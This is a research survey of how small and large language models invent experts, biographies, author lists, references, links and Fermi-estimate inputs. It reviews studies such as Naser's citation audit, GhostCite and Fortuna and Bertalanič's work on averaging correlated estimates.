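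The results for the first four subjects look like imperfect copying, but copying alone would hardly turn 0.5% into 49%, as in the cake-baking result. The models also learned to reuse the figure 47%, which appeared in generated texts on the unrelated subjects of drug approval, code review and Roman concrete. An invented survey result like the one in Whitmore's post could have a similar origin.

The experiment shows that a fictional expert can pass from a large model's writing into the weights of a 1-billion-parameter model, but not how often that small model would mention her in an ordinary chat, because the scoring rule exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed and each model was fine-tuned on a single subject.

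In ordinary training, other text dilutes such names, but model-written text can still be a large part of the training data. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, synthetic text made up 40% of the tokens in Phi-4's pretraining, and Phi-4 was trained on each synthetic text about 14 times on average. If the models that wrote this text overused certain names, Phi-4 had many chances to learn them.

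### When the user supplies the name

Sometimes the user provides the name and the model invents only the biography, as Phi-4 does with some "Who is X?" questions. An appendix to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* describes how Microsoft tried to reduce invented answers in general through training. Without this training, Phi-4 almost never responded that it did not have the answer. If asked who the 297th-highest-ranked tennis player was, it would make up a plausible answer.

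Microsoft ran Phi-4 several times on each of a set of trivia questions to estimate how often it answered correctly. For each question, the larger GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, a refusal, and a nonsensical version of the question with a refusal to answer it. Microsoft then fine-tuned Phi-4 to give the correct answer to questions it had usually got right, and to refuse nonsensical questions and those it had usually got wrong.

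A second stage trained Phi-4 on pairs of replies, one marked as better. Correct answers were ranked above refusals for questions Phi-4 sometimes got right, and refusals were ranked above wrong answers for questions it sometimes got wrong. The pairs included only the first five tokens of each reply, which is usually enough to show whether the model is answering or declining.

After this training, Phi-4 declined to answer far more of the obscure questions in SimpleQA, but it still invented some biographies. One possible reason is that nonsensical trivia questions often look odd, while a question about an invented Paul Renner looks like a question about a real one.

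### False details about a real person

When a model writes a biography of a real but little-known person, it mixes facts it has learned with guesses. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, asked roughly 30 models for his biography and counted the false statements. He is a better source for the right answers than any reference work, and he knows of no one else with his name.

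Gemma 3 1B made two false statements and Molmo 2 8B made five. GPT-OSS 20B, which is above the size limit for a small model, made at least ten. Among small commercial models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano made none, while o4-mini made seven. The much larger GPT-4 also made seven.

These counts are weak evidence about the effect of model size, because each comes from one reply about one person. Reply length also varied. The longest reply, from GPT-OSS 20B, was eight times as long as the shortest, from GPT-5 nano, and a shorter reply has fewer chances for mistakes. Monperrus suspects that smaller models invent specific details more often, but he says this needs further study.

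Many of the errors were close to the truth. Models dated his doctorate to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008, or credited him with a tool that his former students had built without him. These resemble the errors that Cheang and colleagues traced to real associations in a model's memory. Other errors seem to supply details that academic biographies usually include. Five models each gave his research group a different false name with an acronym, such as Gemma's "Software Technology research group", or SOFT.

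### Who wrote this paper?

Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, ran a much larger test of false details about real works. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all large models, the titles and years of 9,108 papers from eight scientific fields and asked for the authors. The prompt required a list of names and did not offer "I don't know" as an option, so the results show what models write when they have to answer.

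The main measure is a Jaccard error rate, which compares the model's list of authors with the real one:

error rate = (H + U) / (M + H + U)

M is the number of names on both lists, H is the number only the model gave, and U is the number of real authors it missed. If a paper has five authors and the model gives five names, three of them right, then M is 3, H is 2 and U is 2, so the error rate is 4/7, or 57%. This is higher than the share of the model's names that were wrong (40%) because it also counts the two authors the model missed. A wrong name may belong to a real researcher who had nothing to do with the paper, so the test measures false bylines and not only invented people.

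For papers with at most two citations, the error rate was above 98% in all three models. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, it fell to 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Citation counts stand in for how often a paper appears in training text, and the results fit the theory that models mostly guess at rare facts. Of the 1.92 million papers from which Zhong and colleagues drew their sample, 79% had fewer than 33 citations.

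The models also seem to have learned how long author lists usually are. For papers with a single author, they gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong. They gave 3.1 names for papers in medicine, where large teams are common, and 2.1 for papers in mathematics.

The wrong names were much more varied than the names of the fictional experts. GPT-4o's wrong names included 4,762 different surnames that a classifier labelled as English or Western. Chinese surnames made up 17% of the wrong names across the test, close to their 16% share in the collection. A real title and year probably give a model more information than a request for "a fictional researcher", which would make it less likely to repeat its most common names.

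### Recognizing authors without recalling them

GPT-4o did far better when it only had to choose the right author list from four. In the first version, the three wrong lists contained random authors from the same field. In a harder version, each wrong list kept the first author and replaced one other name with one of the first author's real collaborators. For single-author papers, the wrong answers were three of the author's collaborators. The accuracy figures below are adjusted so that blind guessing scores zero.

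| Citations | Wrong names when listing authors (average of three models) | GPT-4o's choice among lists, random authors | GPT-4o's choice among lists, one collaborator swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 98% | 79% | 53% |
| 17–32 | 94% | 93% | 66% |
| 129–256 | 86% | 98% | 79% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 58% | 98% | 87% |
| More than 4,096 | 24% | 100% | 95% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models mostly fail to retrieve authors they have some knowledge of. If so, GPT-4o stores a good deal of information about obscure papers but can't produce it on request. The drop from 79% to 53% suggests that part of its success in the easier version came from clues such as which names belong together or suit the topic.

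The harder version may also contain a clue. If the three wrong lists change different names, the right list has the most in common with the others, and a model could pick it without knowing the paper. This shortcut doesn't work for papers with one or two authors, so separate results for them would be a better test. Small models may also recognize fewer author lists.

The closest results come from two open models somewhat above the size limit for small models, Mistral Small 3.2 with 24 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 32 billion. About 97% of the author names they gave were wrong. Zhong and colleagues recorded the models' activations at the last token of the prompt, before either model had written a name, and trained a linear predictor on them to estimate each paper's citation count on a logarithmic scale. It explained 62% of the variation for Qwen3 and 59% for Mistral, while a predictor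 that used only the title explained 13%.

These models therefore contain a signal of how well known a paper is before they start listing authors. A developer might be able to use it to make a model decline to answer, much as familiar names affect refusals in Gemma 2. But the signal only roughly indicates whether the model will list the right authors. Even among the tenth of papers with the highest predicted citation counts, the error rate was 84% for Qwen3 and 88% for Mistral.

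Zhong and colleagues also changed the activations directly. For each model, they took 50 papers whose authors the model could normally name and pushed the activations away from the pattern typical of correct answers. The error rate rose from 10% to 70% for Qwen3 and from 36% to 82% for Mistral, while random changes of the same size raised it to at most 48% for Qwen3 and 52% for Mistral. Pushing in the opposite direction did not produce the right authors for papers that the models got wrong.

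## Invented references

Zhong and colleagues gave their models a real title and asked only for the authors. When a user asks for sources on a topic, the model must also supply the title, journal, year and page numbers, and it can get any of them wrong.

### Building a reference field by field

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, a large commercial model, for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model cited a paper that does not exist.

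| Field | What GPT-4.1 wrote | Where it seems to come from |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora | At least two names from a real study |
| Title | "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | A real title up to the colon, then invention |
| Journal | *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* | A real journal |
| Year | 2010 | Invention |
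| Volume, issue and pages | 12(1), 1–10 | Invention |

Inventing a reference is like inventing the fake post about giving up a smartphone, in which each detail made the next one more likely. A question about customer data makes the surnames of marketing researchers likely. The names and the topic then make a marketing title likely, often with a colon in the middle, as in many academic titles. The title suggests a marketing journal, a volume number usually follows a journal's name, and ten pages is a reasonable length for an article. The model only produces a likely continuation at each step, without checking whether the whole reference exists.

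The DOI is the part of a reference that most needs to be exact. It starts with "10.", followed by a number for the publisher and a string for the document. A model can learn a publisher's number and usual format from other references, so an invented DOI can look valid. But if one character is wrong, the DOI leads nowhere or to a different paper.

### Which details a model remembers

Niimi then asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and told it to leave a field blank if it was unsure. Niimi checked the 100 references by hand. Fifteen were entirely right, 68 described a real paper with at least one wrong detail, and 17 matched no paper.

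The references were more accurate for papers with more citations, as Zhong and colleagues found for author lists. Niimi scored how closely each reference resembled the real record and fitted the scores with a curve whose midpoint was at about 90 citations. Niimi also reports that GPT-4.1 reproduced records almost word for word above 1,248 citations. This threshold is doubtful because it is the lowest citation count in the group of nearly perfect references, and Niimi's examples of errors include papers with 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations.

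In the last of these, the model gave the author names from a famous paper on generative adversarial networks, a method for generating images, but gave the title as "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". The lead author, Ian Goodfellow, has two highly cited papers with nearly identical titles, and other researchers have surveyed the subject. Niimi suggests that the model blended them. If so, a paper's fame can cause this kind of error as well as prevent others.

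Among the 68 partly wrong references, titles and first authors became accurate at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journals were mostly wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers were erratic even for well-known papers. This is probably because many web pages mention a paper's title and first author, but its page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists.

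The accuracy of the year was almost unrelated to the citation count. Niimi concludes that the model guesses a year from when research on the topic was most active. Some of the wrong years may simply come from the prompt, which asked for recent papers and included a sample entry dated 2023. In all four of Niimi's published comparisons of wrong and real records, the model wrote 2023, although the real papers date from 2020 to 2022. The comparison of fields also left out the 15 fully correct references, so it missed 15 correct years.

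### Results for small open models

Small models do much worse when they produce references from memory. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for a fixed number of references in each of 40 areas of computer science. They searched academic databases and the web for each title and counted the reference as invalid if they found no title at least 90% similar. By this measure, 87% of the references from Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, were invalid. The figure for UI-TARS-1.5-7B was 79%, but ByteDance built that model to operate computer screens, and fewer than half of its replies followed the requested format. DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger model, had the lowest rate, at 14%.

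Size does not explain all the differences, since GPT-5 had a rate of 51% and Grok 4 Fast had 80%. When asked for papers on artificial intelligence, Grok produced no valid references, mostly because it combined parts of the example papers in the prompt to make titles.

Goyal reports a similar rate on a different subject in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student project at Stanford. Llama 3.1 8B invented 85.5% of the references it gave when answering real medical questions.

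The best evidence on DOIs comes from *ArxEval* (Sinha, Virk and colleagues, 2025), which shuffled the words of two real titles together and asked 15 open models, with 7 to 22 billion parameters, for the titles and DOIs of two related papers. On average, 17.75% of a model's DOIs existed, and none belonged to the title given with it. Mistral 7B gave 425 DOIs, of which 109 existed. Gemma 2 9B gave only one and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 only four, too few for their rates to mean much. Models might also do better with an ordinary question than with a scrambled title. Still, the test shows that a working DOI is poor evidence that a reference is real unless someone opens it and compares the titles.

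### How Naser's audit decides what is real

The most detailed comparison of commercial models is Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. Naser collected 69,557 references from ten models on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and looked for each one in three databases of scholarly papers. Its headline rates depend heavily on how it matches a reference to a database record:

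score = 60·T + 20·A + 20·Y

T is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both titles. A measures the overlap between the authors' surnames, and Y measures whether the years match. A reference scoring 80 or more counts as real. In the headline results, any reference with a lower score counts as hallucinated.

If a model gives the exact title and year of a real paper but invents every author, the reference scores 60 + 0 + 20 = 80 and passes. This gap is serious because models often fail to recall a paper's authors even when they have its title.

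The rule can also reject a reference that most readers could use to find the paper. If a real title has 12 different words and the model gives only the five before the colon, T is 5/12, which earns 25 points. Even with the right authors and year, the total is only 65, so the reference counts as hallucinated.

Naser divided the rejected references by score. Of these, 58.3% scored 65 to 79 and were probably real papers with distorted details. Another 31% were "near misses" with scores of 50 to 64, and 4.7% only loosely resembled a real paper. The remaining 6.0% scored below 30, and Naser calls these fabrications. Out of every 1,000 references, 583 were accepted as real, 243 were probably real, 129 were near misses, 20 were loose resemblances and 25 were fabrications.

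The last figure undercounts papers that do not exist, because some of them score as near misses. Suppose there is a real paper called "Seismic Design of Steel Moment Frames" and a model cites "Seismic Design of Timber Moment Frames", which nobody wrote, with the same year and different authors. The titles share five of their seven distinct words, which earns 43 points, and the matching year adds 20, so the invented paper scores 63 and counts as a near miss.

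Naser had GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model, search the web for 225 of the references. The model classified as real all 75 of the accepted references, 71 of the 75 that scored 65 to 79, and 8 of the 75 that scored lower. If those shares hold for the whole collection, about 17% of the references cited papers that do not exist. This estimate relies on small samples and another model's classifications, but it is probably closer to the truth than the 2.5% that Naser calls fabrications or the 41.7% that the rule rejects.

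### Naser's rates for ten models

The table shows the headline rates and the rates when scores of 65 or more are accepted. None of the ten models meets this report's definition of a small model. The GPT models and the two versions of Claude Haiku are small commercial models of undisclosed size, and the others all have more than 15 billion parameters.

| Model | References | Rejected below 80 | Rejected below 65 |
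|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

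The smaller model did worse in both families that allow a comparison. GPT-5-nano had a higher rate than GPT-5-mini, as did Llama 4 Scout compared with Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models were not always better. OpenAI's rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, while Anthropic's rose from 48.8% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With the looser cutoff, all four differences shrink but keep their direction. The gap between the two Llama models falls from 16 points to 6.

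The totals probably also include references that the models copied. In some prompts, Naser asked for at least eight papers from memory, but in others he supplied a list of real papers and asked the model to choose five. The number of replies implies that each model received 606 prompts of each kind. A model that always gave eight papers from memory and five from a list would produce 7,878 references, close to the totals for several models in the table.

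GPT-5-mini produced only 3,555 references. If it chose five papers from every list, 3,030 of these came from the lists and only 525 from memory, so its 11.4% rate would be little evidence of what it does without a list. The same calculation gives GPT-5-nano 263 references from memory, but the rule rejected 767 of its references, so either it chose fewer than five papers from some lists or some of its real references failed the match. Even so, the low rates of the two GPT-5 models may be largely due to how seldom they cited from memory.

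### Recent papers and familiar fields

Naser used two wordings when asking models to supply references from memory. The rule rejected 74.1% of references when the prompt asked for significant recent advances and 55.0% when it asked for the most important and influential papers. These rates can't cover the whole collection, because the overall rate of 41.7% would then have to lie between them. They most likely cover only the requests from memory, since Naser's published prompts use the two wordings only there. If so, they are a better guide than the table to what happens when someone asks a chatbot without web access for sources.

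All ten models did worse when asked for recent work, by 12 to 24 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than the exact rates. Xu and colleagues also found more invalid references among recent dates, with 28% invalid for 2000 and 99% for 2025. Few papers from a model's last months of training have had time to appear often in other texts, and the model has seen none from after its training ended.

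The rejection rate also varies by field. In Naser's audit, it was 26.6% for AI and 50.1% for structural engineering, where more of the literature is behind paywalls.

### Demands for citations

Naser also reports that no model gave references unless asked, and concludes that prompts cause citation hallucination. The evidence is 3,030 replies explaining a topic, none of which contained a formal reference. However, the models were instructed not to cite any papers or authors in these replies, so the result shows only that they can leave references out when told to, not what they do when nobody mentions references.

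Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, come closer to testing the effect of the request. They had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents under different instructions. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, the systems more often made unsupported claims about concepts. Thirty-six documents are few for four systems, but the pattern is plausible. A model told to cite sources has to supply references even if it knows no suitable ones, and dropping the requirement may only move the inventions from the reference list into the text.

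A request can also contain conflicting demands. Naser's prompt told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed and to list at least eight. A model that can reliably cite only three suitable papers has to break one of those instructions, and invented papers would be less obvious to the user than a list that is five short.

### Models with web search

Models still make mistakes in references when they have web search, though it should help by letting them copy a reference instead of recalling it. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with the models' own search tools. The researchers supplied the titles and leading authors of 931 real papers and asked for complete entries in BibTeX, a format that reference software can read. The models got 83.6% of the fields right,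 but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct.

Errors spread at random would have left only about a quarter of the entries entirely correct. The actual share was higher, so the errors must cluster. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the authors, title and venue were often all wrong because the model had described a different paper. Other entries had a single mistake, such as a wrong page number.

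Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, which Rao and Callison-Burch take as a sign that the models rely on memory even when they can search. Poor search results must also be part of the reason, because GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for 2026, although its training data ended before either year.

Language models also invent links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, examined the links in answers from ten commercial systems. They counted a link as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy, so the count can include real pages that went offline without being archived. The share of invented links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for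 a Gemini system that carries out long research tasks.

Among the small commercial models, GPT-4o mini with search had a rate of 8.7%, compared with 8.8% for its larger version, and GPT-4.1 mini had a rate of 7.4%, compared with 5.4%. Each figure is based on only 300 to 400 links, too few to tell whether size made a difference. None of the dead links from these four models had an archived copy, while more than half of those from the two Claude models led to pages that had once existed. The lack of archived copies suggests that the OpenAI models made up some addresses instead of taking them from search results.

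A small model may also fail to use a correction. Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5-nano a tool for checking links, but the model kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 48 invented links remained after up to 14 rounds.

Of these search tests, only the one by Xu and colleagues included small open models. Turning on web search together with step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect on the rate of invalid references across the 13 models they tested.

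### False citations in the prompt

A model can also receive an invented reference, for instance when a user pastes in another model's answer. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) gave three models false claims with and without a made-up attribution. In one example, experts at a pop culture website supposedly say that the Backstreet Boys formed in 1998. The table shows the share of replies that a judge model marked as hallucinated.

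| Model | No citation | Random source | Source suited to the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62% | 78% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 53% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24% | 64% | 61% |

The judge, GPT-4.1, was right only 75.2% of the time on an existing hallucination test, and it sometimes marked a reply as hallucinated because the source in it was implausible. Some of the increase may therefore come from models repeating the source they were given. That would also help explain why random sources had a larger effect than suitable ones.

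In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) tested models on true claims as well as false ones. With a made-up citation attached, the error rate on true claims rose from about 20% to 24% for Gemma 3 4B, from 36% to 41% for Phi-4 Mini (about 4 billion parameters), and from 21% to 44% for Llama 3.1 8B. On false claims, it fell by about 14 percentage points for Llama but rose by up to 5 for Gemma and Phi.

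Llama seems to have become more likely to reject any claim that came with a citation, since an error on a true claim generally means that the model denied it. As a result, it made fewer errors on false claims but more on true ones. Gemma and Phi became slightly worse on both. Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models tested, so the models were not reacting only to signs that a citation was fake. The prestige of the journal made almost no difference.

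Khurana and colleagues describe a true claim with a fake citation as the worst condition for every model, but in their own figures Gemma 3 4B had an error rate of 24% in that condition and 42% for false claims with no citation. Their results for Llama also differ from what Mao and colleagues found in Falcon and Mistral, where fake citations made false claims more successful. The two studies used different models, prompts and judges, so it is unclear which of these explains the difference.

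### Invented references in published papers

People have also published references that models invented. Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. After a month of manual checking, they confirmed that 739 references were invalid. They could not trace 603 of these, and the other 136 had errors such as a wrong title. One invalid reference, in a 2025 paper from a major AI conference, credited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" to Alex Brown and James Wilson. The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

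People mistyped titles and copied one another's faulty references before chatbots existed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, a much larger audit that covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles. For each month, they measured the share of references whose titles they couldn't find anywhere. This share was stable until late 2022, so they treated that earlier level as the normal error rate and counted only the excess as hallucinated.

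By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections would contain 146,932 invented references from 2025 if the trends up to August continued for the rest of the year. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August total, and the estimate for it is based on a 10% sample of papers.

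The method can't identify individual references as hallucinated or show which models wrote them. The link to language models is indirect but fairly strong, because the excess was larger in fields and papers whose wording showed more signs of AI use. The audit also misses every reference that has a real title but invented authors or a false DOI, which is the kind of error found in most of Niimi's 100 references.

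Most of the affected papers had only a few untraceable references among many real ones, which suggests that the authors accepted a model's suggestions without checking each one. Later checks caught few of them. An estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had untraceable references with their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of those references remained.

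Some of these invented references now have Google Scholar entries because several papers cite them. A researcher who finds one of these entries may assume that the paper exists. The audit also counted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so it will have missed the invented references that are cited most.

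## Made-up inputs and false confidence in Fermi estimation

A guess is harder to check than a reference, which anyone can check by looking for the paper. Fermi problems, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, require guessing because they ask for quantities that nobody can easily measure or look up, such as the amount of water a school uses in a week. The usual method is to break the quantity into inputs that are easier to guess, then multiply or divide them.

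Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, collected 928 such problems from websites, quizzes and competitions in a set called realFP. Their solution to the school problem is:

7 days × 18 litres per pupil per day × 516 pupils = 65,016 litres

Researchers usually measure errors in such estimates in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

error = log₁₀(estimate) − log₁₀(true value)

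An error of +1 means the estimate is ten times too high, and −2 means it is a hundred times too low. When inputs are multiplied, these errors add. If the guess for water per pupil is ten times too high and the guess for the number of pupils is ten times too low, the errors cancel and the estimate of total water use is right. An accurate final answer is therefore weak evidence that the inputs were accurate.

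### When a guess becomes a fabrication

Guessing an input is fine if the reader can see that it is a guess. In the reply below, written to illustrate the problem, the reader can't see this.

> According to the 2019 National Schools Water Audit, pupils use 18 litres a day. The average school has 516 pupils, so a school uses 65,016 litres a week. There is a 99% chance that the true figure is between 60,000 and 70,000 litres.

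The reply invents the audit and presents 516 as a known average when it is a guess. The range is also far too narrow, since counting five school days instead of seven would give 46,440 litres, which is outside it. "Say 20 litres a day and 500 pupils" would convey nearly the same estimate honestly.

The realFP solution has a similar fault. One of its supporting facts is that a school has 516 students, but it doesn't name the school. Kalyan and colleagues acknowledge that these facts are not always accurate, because the annotators relied on their own experience as well as the web. A model fine-tuned on such solutions could learn to state its guesses as facts.

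### Pennies over Pennsylvania

The answers that researchers use for scoring can also be wrong. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduces FermiEval, a test built from questions set for Science Olympiad, an American school competition. The answer key gives only a power of ten, so the printed answer for the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania is 13, meaning 10¹³.

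Pennsylvania has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres, or 1.19 × 10¹¹ square metres. A US penny is 19.05 millimetres across, so its face covers 2.85 × 10⁻⁴ square metres. Dividing the areas gives

1.19 × 10¹¹ / 2.85 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁴

Laying round coins in a square grid leaves gaps, which would reduce the number to about 3.3 × 10¹⁴, but the exponent would still be 14. The printed number of pennies would cover only about 2.4% of the state. Losing one factor of ten would explain the mistake, because 4 × 10¹³ has an exponent of 13.

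A model that answered "between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵" would be right but would be marked wrong under the answer key. The sample answer to another question, which asks how many feet of wrapping would label enough soup cans to fill an Olympic pool, does not have this problem. The pool holds roughly 2 million cans, and each needs about a foot of label, which agrees with the printed exponent of 6.

The realFP answer key also has errors. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues, 2025) dropped two of realFP's 558 test questions because their answers were inaccurate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) found 29 questions out of 529 on which 15 models agreed closely with one another but differed from the key by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude. Four of these had answers that could be checked independently,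 and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed.

This method misses errors in the answer key when the models disagree with one another or make the same mistake as the key. Still, removing the 29 questions lowered the models' median error only from 1.86 to 1.78 orders of magnitude, so the answer-key errors this method can find explain little of the models' poor performance.

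### How far off the models are

Fortuna and Bertalanič's study is the most detailed test of small models on Fermi problems. They asked 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, 11 of them small, the 529 questions and collected 2.51 million answers. Depending on the model, a single answer was within a factor of about three of the answer key on 12% to 34% of questions, and off by more than a factor of 100 on 30% to 63%. The table shows eight of the models.

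| Model (parameters) | Within a factor of about 3 | Off by more than a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 13.8% | 55.5% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 13.6% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 11.9% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 18.6% | 42.0% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 20.5% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3 (14 billion) | 22.9% | 41.8% |
| gpt-oss (21 billion) | 34.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 28.0% | 33.8% |

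An older comparison suggests that some of these answers are worth little. Kalyan and colleagues give an exact answer 1 point and deduct a third of a point for each order of magnitude of error, down to zero. Answering "1,000" to every question scores 0.22 on average. Under the same rule, Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B scored 0.44 to 0.47 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.47 to 0.50, depending on the prompt.

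Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off the models' long thinking and prompted them to give the final number first and the reasoning afterwards. The models may therefore have produced inputs to justify a number they had already chosen, much as ChatGPT justified an opening "yes" or "no" in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Models that work through the inputs before answering might do better.

### Estimates shrink towards a million

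Each of the 15 models overestimated quantities below a million on average and underestimated those above a billion. The typical crossover from overestimating to underestimating was at about a million.

The published trend for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 predicts an estimate of about 3,000 when the true answer is 100, and about 5 billion when the true answer is a trillion.

Shrinking estimates towards the middle is partly what a sensible guesser with little information would do. The middle half of realFP's answers lie between about 60 and 40,000,000, so a guess of a million is less likely to be wildly wrong than a guess of 10²⁰. Fortuna and Bertalanič also calculated the straight-line correction that would bring each model's estimates closest to the truth. It pulled the estimates even closer together, probably because many of the extreme ones were mistakes. Stretching a model's estimates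 away from a million would therefore not help.

### Why thirty answers are little better than one

People often average several guesses in the hope that the errors will cancel. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with teams of up to 30 copies of the same model, averaging their answers on the logarithmic scale. They split the error of each answer into three parts:

error = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is the additional error shared by all its answers to one question, and u is the random error, which differs between answers. Suppose the true value is 10,000 and a model's answers range from 300,000 to 3 million, centred on 1 million. The shared error, μ + c, is two orders of magnitude, and the random error is at most about half an order of magnitude. Averaging the answers gives 1 million, which is still 100 times too high.

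Let A be the variance of c across questions and B the average variance of u. The shared fraction is ρ = A/(A + B). Leaving μ aside, the average squared error is A + B for one answer and A + B/N for the average of N answers, because averaging reduces only the random part. Dividing the first by the second shows how many answers with unrelated errors the N answers are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

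The median ρ across the models was 0.906. For 30 answers,

N_eff = 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 30 / 27.27 ≈ 1.10

Even an unlimited number of answers would be worth only 1/0.906, or about 1.104.

By this calculation, averaging 30 answers cuts the squared error by about 9%. Fortuna and Bertalanič's main measure, the average absolute error with each error capped at five orders of magnitude, fell by a median of only 1.7%. The drop was smaller because averaging reduces absolute error only when some answers are too high and others too low. If all 30 are too high, their average is exactly as far from the truth as the answers are on average.

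The largest reduction in error was 5.4%. If each model's answers had been equally likely to fall above or below the truth on every question, combining 30 answers would have cut the error by 74% to 79%. The answers in a team were close to statistically independent once the shared error was taken into account. The models were therefore making separate guesses, but those guesses were wrong in the same direction.

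The tendency to shrink estimates towards a million explained a median of only 17% of the shared component, A. Different models tended to make similar errors on the same questions, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 after that tendency was removed. This may be because the models learned from similar text or because the questions are misleading, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

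Averaging works better when a model's guesses scatter around the truth. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as how many marbles fit in a cup. Fortuna and Bertalanič report that, in that study, taking the median of 30 attempts helped weak models a lot and the strongest not at all. In their own test, Fortuna and Bertalanič used 15 questions of this kind. The 21-billion-parameter gpt-oss had a ρ of only 0.194, and combining 30 answers cut its error by 21.7%, but the median reduction across models was only 2.1%.

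### Debate and mixed teams

Letting the models discuss their answers made them agree more but barely improved their accuracy. In teams of five copies of one model, each copy saw the others' answers and revised its own twice. The typical spread within a team fell by 93%, but the shared error hardly changed. The average error was 2.28 orders of magnitude for a single answer, 2.25 for the average of five answers and 2.23 after discussion. The full process reduced the error by 2.1% compared with a single answer and required generating 15 times as many answers.

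In a second experiment, the spread still fell by 78% even though the models were told in the revision prompt that consensus was not the goal and that they should not drift towards the group. When each copy instead saw only its own earlier answer, revision helped at least as much as debate, although the spread grew. If five models settle on the same number after a discussion, their agreement therefore does not amount to five separate confirmations.

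Because of a software fault, at least one model in 22.5% of these teams received an incorrect version of another model's number. Leaving those teams out did not change the main result, but the fault was more common in debates between different models, and Fortuna and Bertalanič draw no conclusion about those debates.

Averaging the initial answers of five different models with similar accuracy gave an error 6.6% lower than averaging five copies of a single one of those models did on average. However, the mixed team did not reliably beat five copies of its best member. None of the 4,928 possible mixtures was significantly better than a team of copies of gpt-oss, the most accurate model tested.

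### Ranges that miss the truth

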